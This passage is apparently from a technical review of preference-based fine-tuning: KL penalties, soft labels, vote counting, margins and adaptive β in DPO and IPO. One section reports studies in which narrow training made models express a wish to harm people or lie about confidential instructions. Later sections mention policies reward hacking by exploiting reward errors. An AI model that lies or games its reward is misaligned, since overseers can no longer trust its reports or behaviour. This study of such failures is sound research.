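*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a checker that makes mistakes. Without a KL penalty, the share of wrong answers goes to zero if the checker passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and to 100% if it passes wrong ones more often. A barely informative checker therefore leads to the same endpoint as an excellent one, only more slowly. With a penalty, the pull back toward the reference model grows with the gap in log-odds, and training settles where that pull balances the reward, so the endpoint depends on the strength of the evidence. Dropping the penalty, as many developers do for mathematics and code, removes that dependence. In practice, though, runs stop at some point, and a policy trained on weaker evidence for the same number of steps will have moved less.

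### Training examples as evidence about a character

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a looser version of the Bayesian idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, every training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

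The main support comes from cases where narrow training has broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to simple requests also expressed a wish to harm people. Models trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. People who write such code are more likely than others to wish harm, and people who use archaic bird names are more likely to say there are 38 states. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code in the training prompts, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*.

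Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts with odds of 1:99 that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious character would slip a vulnerability into code ten times as often as an honest one. Two examples of such code bring the odds to about even, and three to about 10:1. If the user asked for the vulnerability, both characters would write it equally often, and no number of examples would change the odds.

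Unlike in the standard objective, the number of examples matters here. It also matters what else could explain the examples, and neither a vote share nor a vote count measures that. Even if annotators agree unanimously that a response is the best one for its prompt, training on it could still teach the model something they never considered. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model told to keep its instructions confidential. If the model learns to answer "I don't know" when asked about them, it keeps the secret by lying, and they expect the habit of lying to spread.

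Studies of models' internals provide some independent support. Researchers found a feature (a pattern of internal activity) in GPT-4o that strongly controls misbehavior after training on bad examples. The same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training strengthened a character the model had already learned.

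The strict version of the theory holds that fine-tuning is just conditioning, with hypotheses gaining or losing weight roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Marks and colleagues consider this somewhat too strong. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one, and had the model continue the user's text. It continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model it was built from typically gave each result about half the probability. Pure text prediction would not favor either side of the coin. Post-trained models also contain a small number of features that pretrained models lack, so they learn at least some things from scratch.

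Critics object that the explanation relies on hindsight. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so if the training had *not* made models malicious, supporters could have explained that too. The reply is that the training examples were unusually blatant, and that the theory predicts only more malice than before training, not malice in most answers. This is convincing for this case, but predictions made in advance would support the theory better. The theory makes it plausible that training examples act as evidence, but it has no formula for how far a given number of examples moves a model, so developers can't use it to choose β.

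### When is a reward a likelihood?

The best policy has the form of a posterior for any reward, even one that counts the commas in a response, which is a reason for caution. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, therefore calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and treats choosing a reward scale as designing the likelihood.

Rewards from a Bradley–Terry model come closest to being true log-likelihoods. At β = 1 and on their original scale, the ratio of two responses' exponentiated rewards equals the odds that an annotator prefers one to the other, so the exponentials are likelihoods for the event that a random annotator prefers the response. Rescaling the rewards to a variance of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, breaks this correspondence. Many other rewards never had it. For example, if a language model grades answers from 1 to 5, the formula at β =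 1 makes an answer graded 5 about 55 times as likely, relative to the reference model, as one graded 1, although nothing about the grades supports that ratio.

Even a true likelihood is evidence only that annotators prefer the response, and it carries over any mistake they share. The standard formula also does not account for uncertainty about the reward itself. Averaging over the possible rewards does not solve this, because the exponential gives extra weight to high rewards and so tends to favor responses whose reward is uncertain.

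β has no counterpart in the ordinary form of Bayes' rule, where the likelihood has an exponent of 1. Korbak and colleagues absorb it into the reward, and they acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on choosing such settings. A developer who lowers β from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the log-odds of every vote by ten without having collected any new votes.

Tying 1/β to the number of votes would badly overstate the evidence from close votes. With 510 votes out of 1,000 and 1/β set to 1,000, the final odds for A would exceed 10^17 to one, although coin tosses would produce a majority at least that large about a quarter of the time. Correctly accounting for the number of votes would make the developer surer of the vote share, but it would not by itself push the policy beyond that share.

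Training in stages raises a similar problem of how to count evidence. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), compares alignment methods to the layers of a cake, each using the posterior from the layer below as its prior. This is valid under Bayes' rule if every layer adds new evidence. The reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested in effect count the same evidence once per stage, yet they beat every fixed β on summaries. This result is evidence against treating the Bayesian formula as a guide to the best training procedure.

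### Is a model of text a good prior?

The reference model's probabilities reflect what people write and what developers chose to demonstrate. A response may be rare because it is bad or because few people could have written it, and the penalty is the same in either case.

Critics of the Bayesian reading see no value in staying close to a model trained on web text for its own sake. They argue that if one response is best, the model should give it every time, and that developers who want varied answers should reward variety directly, since resemblance to web text is a strange way to get it. They consider the KL penalty useful for practical reasons, because it keeps the policy trying different responses and slows its change enough for the reward model to stay accurate. Other ways of controlling the speed of change might then work just as well.

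Defenders reply that this assumes the feedback can eventually be trusted. If nobody can judge reliably whether a model's answers to hard questions are true, staying close to human text may be one of the few protections against bad feedback. Korbak argues in his thesis that developers will never be certain of having the right reward, while human text contains much implicit information about what people want. Some defenders also want a system that predicts what a certain kind of person would write, rather than an agent that has to choose actions. Conditioning on evidence is the right operation for such a predictor but much harder to justify for an agent.

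One argument for the Bayesian view looks weaker now than it did in 2022. Korbak and colleagues argued then that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty degenerates, while other methods that minimize divergence from a target work well, so minimizing divergence must explain the success. Many developers have since trained strong models without the penalty on tasks with checkable answers. People also sometimes read too much into the theory. The best policy under the KL-penalized objective is a posterior, but it is a further hypothesis that policies trained in practice behave like conditioned versions of the base model.

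Part of the dispute is about what a divided vote means. On the fiancé prompt, a policy that recommends candor 80% of the time reflects a real difference of opinion, and a developer may want to preserve it. Suppose instead that the question is which of two drugs is safe to take with alcohol, and eight of ten annotators pick the right one. The vote share is the same, so the standard objective treats the two cases alike. The posterior at β = 1 is again 80:20, and the policy recommends the wrong drug to one user in five. But if the annotators judged independently and each was right 80% of the time, their eight-to-two vote would favor the right answer by about 4,000 to one (4⁶).

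## Keeping doubt in the labels: soft labels and separate votes

Suppose ten annotators split eight to two in favor of A on the fiancé prompt. Developers can store ten separate labels, a *soft label* of 0.8, or a *majority-vote label*, which records only that A won. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that standard reward modeling collapses split votes into majority labels. An eight-to-two vote then looks the same as a unanimous one, and no choice of β can restore the difference. Some researchers therefore look for the problem in the labels, which are set before any rule about distance is applied.

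### How majority votes inflate the reward

In *How many labelers do you have?* (2022, revised October 2026), Cheng, Asi and Duchi compare the two ways of using several votes. In their model, each example is a list of numbers x, and m labelers independently answer yes with probability σ(θ·x). The direction of θ determines which answer is more likely, and its length determines how lopsided the votes are. They fit a logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, once to all the votes and once to the majority-vote labels.

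With enough examples, the fit to all votes recovers θ. The fit to majority votes recovers the direction of θ but overestimates its length by a factor that grows in proportion to √m, because it estimates the chance that *most* of the m labelers say yes. That chance is closer to 0 or 1 than the chance that a single labeler says yes. The table shows the difference for nine labelers.

| Chance that one annotator prefers A | Log-odds | Chance that most of nine prefer A | Log-odds | Inflation |
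|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 73% | 1.01 | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 1.39 | 98% | 3.91 | 2.8 times |

Cheng and colleagues study classifiers, not language models, but their result suggests that training on majority votes can move a language model further than the votes justify. The best policy depends on reward differences divided by β. If a reward model trained on majority votes of nine annotators overstates every difference nearly threefold, the effect should be about the same as dividing β by three. A developer who set β to 1 to reproduce the vote share would get a policy that chooses A 98% of the time when 80% of people prefer it. If some prompts had nine annotators and others had one, the effective β would differ between them.

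This sharpening helps when the majority is likely to be right, as on the question of which drug is safe with alcohol, but it hides the real difference of opinion about the fiancé. Unfortunately, the amount of sharpening depends on the number of annotators, not on the kind of question.

Developers who receive only the majority-vote labels can't easily undo the inflation. Cheng and colleagues prove that different combinations of the length of θ, the number of labelers and the pattern of their errors can produce exactly the same majority labels. To correct the scale, a developer would need to know how many people voted and the pattern of their errors.

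Separate votes also give more precise estimates of the direction of θ if the model of the votes is right. In the standard case, the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/m with separate votes, but only 1/√m with majority labels. A majority label is informative mainly when the vote could have gone either way, and fewer examples are that close as the number of labelers grows.

The advantage shifts to majority votes when the model of the votes is wrong, for example because some labelers are more careful than others. Beyond some point, adding votes to each example stops improving the estimate from all votes, while the estimate from majority votes keeps improving at its slower rate. Bradley–Terry is at best a rough description of how people judge answers, so this is a serious argument for majority votes if the aim is to rank responses correctly. Majority votes still inflate the scale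 by about √m, however.

The argument also assumes, even in the less orderly case, that all labelers lean toward the same answer on each example and differ only in how reliably they choose it. If two annotators in ten sincerely believe that keeping quiet about the fiancé is kinder, the theorem does not apply, because those two lean toward a different answer. In experiments on two real datasets and a partly synthetic one, Cheng and colleagues got better-calibrated probabilities and fewer classification errors using all the votes than using majority labels.

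### From one vote to an unlimited reward

Most comparisons in preference datasets have a single label, which DPO overfits whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain why in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Let the *shift* be the change in the log-odds of A over B from the reference model to the policy. For one vote in favor of A, the DPO loss is

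−ln σ(β × shift).

Raising β makes the loss flatten out sooner, but a larger shift always lowers the loss, so training on this vote alone would stop only when the model gives B zero probability.

A small sample of annotators is often unanimous even when people in general disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 52% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is less affected by unanimous labels because reward models usually underfit. Regularization keeps their scores finite, which keeps the policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

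Their remedy is IPO, which rewards vote shares instead of log-odds. With τ as IPO's counterpart to β, its loss for one vote in favor of A is

(shift − 1/(2τ))²,

and training on it stops at a shift of 1/(2τ). A vote for B has its minimum at −1/(2τ). If a share p of the votes favors A, the average loss is lowest at the average of these targets:

p × 1/(2τ) − (1 − p) × 1/(2τ) = (p − ½)/τ.

The table compares where DPO and IPO end up when training uses every vote. The last two columns assume a 50:50 reference model and coefficients chosen so that the two methods agree on a six-to-four vote.

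| Share of votes for A | Shift under DPO | Shift under IPO | Probability of A, DPO with β = 1 | Probability of A, IPO with τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41/β | 0.10/τ | 60% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1.39/β | 0.30/τ | 80% | 77% |
| 0.95 | 2.94/β | 0.45/τ | 95% | 86% |
| 1 | no limit | 0.50/τ | 100% | 88% |

With majority-vote labels, every row would look like the last row of the table. IPO would still limit how far the policy moves, but a narrow majority would move it as far as a unanimous vote.

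Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both methods on toy problems with a few possible responses and no language model. In one problem, they compared each pair of three responses once, and one response won both of its comparisons. DPO produced a policy that always chose that response, at every coefficient they tried. IPO kept the policy near the uniform reference model when the coefficient was high.

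*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO exaggerates slight preferences and understates strong ones because it sets the same target for every pair. This objection is right when a pair has only one label and the model can tell that pair apart from all others. When the model treats many similar prompts alike, training averages their votes, and the endpoint again follows the vote share.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses but not the policy's distance from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C a probability of one third each, and the data compare only A with B. A policy that gives them 40%, 20% and 40% has the same IPO loss as one that gives them 4%, 2% and 94%, because both favor A over B by two to one. But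 their KL distances from the reference model are 0.04 and 0.83 nats.

When there are more than two responses, IPO's result also depends on which ones developers sample for comparison, because it rewards a response for its average chance of beating the sampled responses. Suppose A beats B and C 51% of the time each, while B beats C 99% of the time. If developers sample the three equally often, IPO gives B the largest boost, although a slight majority prefers A to B. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that no fixed way of sampling avoids such cases for all possible preferences. It also shows that when developers train in rounds on the model's own responses and keep updating the reference model, the policy can oscillate or collapse onto a few answers.

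A limited shift also doesn't protect against annotators who share a mistake. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains policies to match the scores of explicit reward models. The method did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

### Soft labels that change the endpoint, and soft labels that change the speed

*Conservative DPO*, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, puts the doubt directly into the DPO loss. For a soft label p, the loss is

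−p × ln σ(β × shift) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−β × shift).

The loss for a soft label p is lowest when σ(β × shift) equals p, so training stops at a shift of ln(p/(1 − p))/β. DPO on separate votes has the same average loss if a share p of the votes favor the response. A soft label of 0.8 therefore has the same effect on this loss as ten votes split eight to two, but it doesn't record how many people voted.

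Conservative DPO originally used one error rate for the whole dataset. At a rate of 10%, every preferred response gets a label of 0.9 and every pair has the same endpoint, 2.2/β. This prevents unlimited shifts but treats clear and doubtful preferences alike. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, lets the chance of a wrong label depend on the example.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different use of the same label. It replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, which simplifies to the loss

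−ln σ((2p − 1) × β × shift).

In effect, each comparison gets its own β. A label of 0.5 makes the loss constant, so a tied comparison has no influence. But for any label above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as the shift grows, just as in ordinary DPO. So for a pair on its own, the soft label changes only the speed of training and puts no limit on the shift.

Before training, conservative DPO and geometric averaging give a comparison with label p the same weight in the update, p − ½, which is 0.3 for a label of 0.8. Once a policy that started at 50:50 has reached 80:20 with β = 1, that weight is zero under conservative DPO but still 0.18 under geometric averaging, close to the 0.20 of ordinary DPO with a yes-or-no label.

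Geometric averaging changes where the policy ends up when comparisons conflict. Suppose the model cannot distinguish two family quarrels, and 90% of annotators favor candor in one while 60% favor silence in the other. With yes-or-no labels, the two labels cancel, and a policy that starts at 50:50 stays there. Conservative DPO with β = 1 settles at 65% candor, the average of 90% and 40%. Geometric averaging settles at about 90% because it gives the doubtful comparison little weight. This is closer to ignoring doubtful comparisons than to keeping doubt in the policy.

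Applying the same idea to IPO multiplies the loss by (2p − 1)². The target for an isolated pair stays at 1/(2τ), whereas *conservative IPO* moves it to (p − ½)/τ.

To compare the methods, the researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. The soft labels came from the probabilities that the larger PaLM 2-L gave to the two possible verdicts. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L, acting as judge, preferred each trained model's response to one it had written itself.

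| Training data | DPO, yes-or-no labels | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO | IPO, yes-or-no labels | Conservative IPO | Geometric IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% | 20.4% | 19.7% | 21.9% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 80.4% | 81.9% | 87.2% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 56.2% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
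| Everyday plans, labels of 0.8 and above removed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 54.1% |

Geometric averaging performed best in every row. Conservative DPO did worst relative to ordinary DPO on the data with the most doubtful labels, where keeping the doubt should have helped most.

Yet conservative DPO had the highest average accuracy of the three DPO methods at predicting preferences. Ordinary DPO predicted 94.0% of labels correctly on pairs like those in its training data, but only 61.6% on pairs with answers from GPT-4 and 66.3% on pairs with answers from GPT-3.5. The researchers conclude that fitting preferences well and writing well are different goals. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so the quality of their writing depended on the single most likely text, not the whole distribution. For example, a policy that ends at 9:4 odds in favor of B, because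 the reference model strongly favored B, would write A 31% of the time if it sampled its answers, but almost never if it always picked the most likely one.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler one that conservative DPO just needed a lower β, since softer labels produce smaller shifts at the same β. The main comparison of β values covers only ordinary DPO, which did best at 0.1, and geometric averaging, which did best at 0.3. PaLM 2-L also both supplied the labels and judged the answers, so the scores reflect agreement with PaLM 2-L, whether or not human annotators would have agreed.

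### Counting the votes

A soft label of 0.8 could come from five people or five hundred. Cho, Park and Lee (2024) add the missing information in *VPO*, short for vote-based preference optimization. They treat the true vote share as unknown and start from a prior centered on one half. After v votes for A and w votes for B, their best estimate of the share is

(v + c) / (v + w + 2c).

The constant c acts like c imaginary votes for each response. Cho and colleagues set it to 1, which amounts to assuming, before any votes are seen, that every vote share is equally likely. They use the estimate as a soft label in conservative DPO or conservative IPO. The table shows three cases starting from a 50:50 reference model, with their coefficient of 0.1.

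| Votes for A | Raw share | VPO target | Final odds for A, DPO version | Final odds for A, IPO version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | about 1,000:1 | 5:1 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | about 9,500:1 | 9:1 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.8 | 81/102 ≈ 0.79 | about 730,000:1 | 19:1 |

Here the amount of feedback does affect the endpoint. A single vote moves the policy less than four votes out of five, and 80 out of 100 move it further still. When votes are almost evenly split, the effect stays small, as it should, even if there are many of them. With 510 votes out of 1,000, the target is still 0.51.

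The DPO column shows that smoothing the label achieves little when β is low. All three policies choose A at least 99.9% of the time, including the one based on a single vote. Smoothing replaces an infinite reward with a finite one, but a small β then magnifies the finite reward until the difference hardly matters. The IPO version preserves more of the distinction at the same nominal coefficient because its shifts start out smaller.

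Cho and colleagues trained the open models Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B on Reddit comments, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained versions with each model's supervised fine-tuned version. The table shows how often the trained versions of LLaMA 7B won.

| Method | Prompts like the training data | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| Conservative DPO, every label 0.9 | 42.3% | 35.0% |
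| Conservative DPO, every label 0.7 | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| VPO, DPO version | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| IPO | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| VPO, IPO version | 49.6% | 51.7% |

Ordinary DPO made the model worse than it was before preference training, and VPO reversed the decline. But a constant label of 0.7, which ignores the votes, achieved about two thirds of VPO's improvement over DPO on familiar prompts and 85% of it on general instructions, so most of the benefit came from softening the labels, not from using the votes. VPO's remaining advantage of about three points is not much larger than the statistical uncertainty. For Pythia, the DPO version of VPO gained half a point on familiar prompts and the IPO version nearly four, with an uncertainty of about two points on each figure.

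The "votes" also weren't the independent comparisons that the formula assumes. On Reddit, people vote on each comment separately, and a comment's score depends partly on how many people see it, so a score of 101 against 9 doesn't mean that 110 people compared the two. For another dataset, Cho and colleagues took quality scores from GPT-4 and raised 2 to the power of each score. A single GPT-4 judgment that scores two answers 8 and 6 then counts as 256 votes to 64. VPO did well on these data, winning 57.4% of comparisons on familiar prompts with Pythia against 50.1% for DPO, but counting independent judgments correctly can't be the reason. These experiments therefore hardly test the formula, although it is a sensible way to account for the amount of feedback.

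### Separating disagreement from a small difference

Even an exact vote share cannot distinguish a slight preference that everyone shares from a strong disagreement between two camps. Fang and colleagues observe that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the reward difference.

One alternative is to give each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The chance that A beats B is then

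Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution, or bell curve. A small gap with a small spread and a large gap with a large spread can now produce the same vote. But comparisons alone cannot separate them. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted votes unchanged.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra yes-or-no labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the low one and a 50% chance of exceeding the high one. Its quality must then have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The researchers took these "anchor" labels from another reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges.

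They trained reward models on four datasets with several judgments per comparison. The table gives results on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, for two of the datasets and a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: Brier score | HelpSteer3: accuracy | HelpSteer3: Brier score |
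|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 0.209 | 79.4% | 0.169 |
| Bradley–Terry, majority-vote labels | 75.9% | 0.194 | 77.7% | 0.178 |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 0.201 | 78.7% | 0.168 |
| Mean and spread, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 0.167 | 83.8% | 0.141 |

Modeling the spread without anchors made little difference. The anchored model did much better, but it was also trained on a strong judge's assessments of individual responses, which the other models never received. Some of its advantage may come from that extra information rather than from separating disagreement from quality. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, however, the soft-label model trained on MultiPref was right 59.3% of the time and the anchored model 58.2%.

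The results for soft labels are mixed. On RewardBench, majority-vote labels did better than soft labels with MultiPref and worse with HelpSteer3. On PPE-P, the soft-label model trained on MultiPref was more accurate and much better calibrated than its majority-vote counterpart, with a Brier score of 0.236 against 0.295.

The reward models differed most clearly when the researchers used them to select responses or train policies, with a larger reward model used in place of human judgment. When each model picked the best of several responses, the soft-label, majority-vote and unanchored models performed about equally well. In reinforcement learning, the policies trained on the majority-vote and unanchored models soon got worse, while the anchored models gave stable results throughout.

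Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, meaning that the policies learned to exploit errors in the reward. The theory of Cheng and colleagues suggests that inflated rewards could be another cause. Inflated rewards don't affect which response is picked as best, because that depends only on the ranking. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, they act like a lower β and let the policy move further. Fang and colleagues did find larger reward differences with majority-vote labels than with soft ones, and without anchors, the comparisons don't fix the scale of the mean rewards. If inflated rewards are the cause, rescaling them or raising β should remove much of the gap between the runs.

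## Weighting each comparison by agreement or strength

A soft label changes the training target. Developers can instead keep a label that records only which response won, and change how much that comparison affects the policy. This weight can depend on how much better annotators thought the winner was, how noisy judgments of the prompt seem to be, or how well the policy already separates the two responses.

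### Margins and weights

The annotators for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of models from Meta, marked each preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). Meta turned these ratings into a *margin*, m, and subtracted it from the reward difference in the reward model's loss:

−ln σ(r(W) − r(L) − m).

The stronger the stated preference, the larger the margin, and the larger the reward difference needed to bring the loss down.

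Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, added a margin to DPO that applies to β × shift, where the shift is the change in the log-odds of the preferred response since the reference model. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL distance. With 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons, all of these runs used the margin, and with 7,500, two thirds did. Knowing the strength of each preference therefore gave more reward per nat of KL distance. But the same sentiment classifier supplied the strengths and scored the results, so the strengths were exact, unlike human ratings.

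*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) compares margins with a simpler use of the same ratings. It multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", which is like repeating a strong comparison three times. Suppose the reward model scores A above B by 1. The margin loss is 2.13 if annotators called A much better, and also 2.13 if they called B slightly better, although the model ranks the pair correctly only in the first case. The multiplied loss is 0.94 in the first case and 1.31 in the second, so the correct ranking gets the lower loss. Reward models trained with the multiplied loss scored 92.7% on RewardBench, against 91.5% for both the margin loss and the ordinary loss. Policies trained with the DPO versions of the three losses scored within the margin of error of each other on two chat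 benchmarks.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes both losses as ad hoc because neither comes from a model of how people choose a rating. Amini and colleagues do give the margin m a statistical meaning, because σ(β × shift − m) is the chance that a noisy reward difference exceeds m. But an annotator who picks "slightly better" means the difference lies between two thresholds, above "no difference" and below "better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead proposes ordinal regression, which learns those thresholds from the data.

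### A noise scale for each prompt

Margins treat a rating of "better" the same way on every prompt, even if people judge some prompts much more erratically than others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a noise scale q for each prompt to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q).

A reward difference of ln 4 produces an 80% vote when q is 1 and a 67% vote when q is 2. The researchers combine the scale with a margin in two ways. Both use the loss −ln σ(score), with

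advantage-only score = β × shift / q − m

whole-residual score = (β × shift − m) / q.

The advantage-only score becomes positive when β × shift exceeds m × q, so a noisier prompt, which has a larger q, requires a larger shift. The whole-residual score becomes positive when β × shift exceeds m, regardless of q. A larger q only makes the loss less sensitive to the shift on either side of that threshold. In both versions, the loss keeps falling as the shift grows past the threshold.

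Estimating q is difficult because most prompts in preference datasets have only one pair of responses, and a single comparison cannot show whether the reward difference is small or the noise is large. Khorasani and colleagues therefore pool information across prompts:

1. They split the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies with margins and no noise scale, each on four of the groups.
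2. They compute β × shift for every comparison with the auxiliary policy that did not train on its prompt.
3. They train a small network to predict q from a numerical summary of the prompt. Its loss is the whole-residual loss plus a penalty for straying from q = 1. They keep q between ½ and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts.
4. They freeze the network and train the final policy.

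In the third step, q decreases when a comparison's shift exceeds its margin and increases when the shift falls short of it. A high q therefore marks prompts on which the auxiliary policies generalize badly. Annotators' disagreement may be the cause, but a hard task or a poorly trained auxiliary policy may also be.

This procedure does not use the votes. In an earlier version, the researchers trained the network to predict how widely annotators' ratings were spread. Its predictions hardly correlated with the actual spread on prompts it had not seen (0.02). The resulting policy still beat DPO on 56% of 400 test prompts and 54% of another 800, so a noise scale can evidently help without measuring disagreement.

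Response length is another complication, because the shift is the sum of the log-ratios of all tokens. At the β of 0.05 used here, a margin of 3 requires a shift of 60 nats, which a long response can reach with a much smaller change per token than a short one. The most successful version of the method therefore divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens and adjusts β to match.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons. A reward model judged the head-to-head comparisons against DPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with stored answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for answer length.

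| Training loss | Wins against DPO, 400 prompts | Wins against DPO, 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 16.39% |
| Margin | 58.13% | 54.75% | 15.72% |
| Margin and noise scale, advantage-only | 54.50% | 53.31% | 15.80% |
| Margin and noise scale, whole-residual | 59.38% | 55.81% | 16.98% |
| Margin and length normalization | 62.00% | 56.56% | 17.83% |
| Margin, noise scale (whole-residual) and length normalization | 68.00% | 65.31% | 21.62% |

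The researchers picked the last version partly for its results on the 400 prompts, so the 800 prompts are a fairer test. The last two rows differ only in the noise scale, and the policy with the scale won 57.7% of the time when the two were compared head to head. This is good evidence that the scale helps when the loss is also normalized for length.

The comparison with DPO doesn't show how much each ingredient contributes. Adding length normalization also meant fitting a new noise scale, so the rise from 55.81% to 65.31% reflects both changes. Without length normalization, the scale made little difference to this model, improving the result by about one point in the whole-residual version and lowering it by one and a half points in the advantage-only version. For a one-billion-parameter model, the scale added five to six points even without normalization. All these runs used a single random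 seed, and the method needs five more training runs than DPO. Shuffling the learned scales among prompts would test whether each prompt needs its own scale or training just benefits from some variation.

### Changing β during training

Some methods adjust β itself as training proceeds, using the policy's own implied rewards. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, start from the gap, the implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. For each batch of comparisons they set

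β = β₀ × (1 + a × (average gap in the batch − running average gap)),

where β₀ is the usual coefficient and a sets the strength of the adjustment. A large gap thus *raises* β and holds the policy closer to the reference model. If the gap reflects how clearly one response is better, this is the reverse of letting distance follow the strength of the evidence.

Their reason is that the policy learns little from easy pairs. If the rejected response is obviously bad, a low β lets the policy overfit to a distinction it can already make, whereas a pair of good responses carries finer information that justifies a larger update. To test this, they made an easier version of a set of human-labeled dialogues by replacing the rejected responses with ones from a small fine-tuned model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a higher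 β helped on the easier ones.

Wu and colleagues also filter the data by sampling 80% of each batch, favoring pairs with typical gaps. They regard very large gaps as uninformative and strongly negative ones as possible labeling errors. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, ordinary DPO won 51.5% of comparisons, changing β raised this to 55.2%, and adding the filter raised it to 57.1%. Setting β separately for each pair worked badly. When 40% of the data came from the easier set, the per-pair version won 17% of comparisons, compared with 29% for ordinary DPO and 35% for the version that sets β for each batch.

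The method can also fail. When Khorasani and colleagues ran it on HelpSteer3 with the eight-billion-parameter Llama, it beat DPO only 9% of the time, and its responses were more than twice as long. On the smaller HelpSteer2 dataset with a one-billion-parameter model, it beat DPO 58% of the time. They tried only three values of a, so better tuning might have prevented the failure.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust β for each pair in nearly the opposite direction. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates whether the policy would separate the two responses better if it had trained with a slightly different β. Estimating this takes no extra training, because the scores a policy would give each next token under a slightly lower β are approximately

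(1 + ε) × current policy's scores − ε × reference model's scores.

If the log-odds of the preferred response rise as β falls, the pair's β becomes β/(1 + ε). If they rise as β rises, it becomes β/(1 − ε). Otherwise it stays the same. The average of these values over the batch becomes the β for the next step.

For responses one token long, the estimated log-odds under the lower β equal the current log-odds plus ε × shift, so β falls if the policy has moved toward the preferred response and rises if it has moved away. This holds only roughly for longer responses, but Lee and colleagues found that the pairs whose β rises have smaller gaps on average. Each step starts from the last batch's average β, so the changes accumulate. With ε at 0.01 and every pair ranked correctly, β would fall from 0.1 to 0.037 in 100 steps, loosening the limit on the policy as it learns.

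On AlpacaEval, Llama 3 trained with ε-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 46.4%, compared with 43.4% for β-DPO and 40.3% for DPO, although the β-DPO and DPO figures come from earlier publications. On human-labeled dialogues, ε-DPO also performed better at a given KL distance than a method that keeps updating the reference model.

Wu and colleagues call a higher β cautious, while Lee and colleagues say that it strengthens the training signal. Each is right over part of the range. The push from one pair is

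β × σ(−β × shift).

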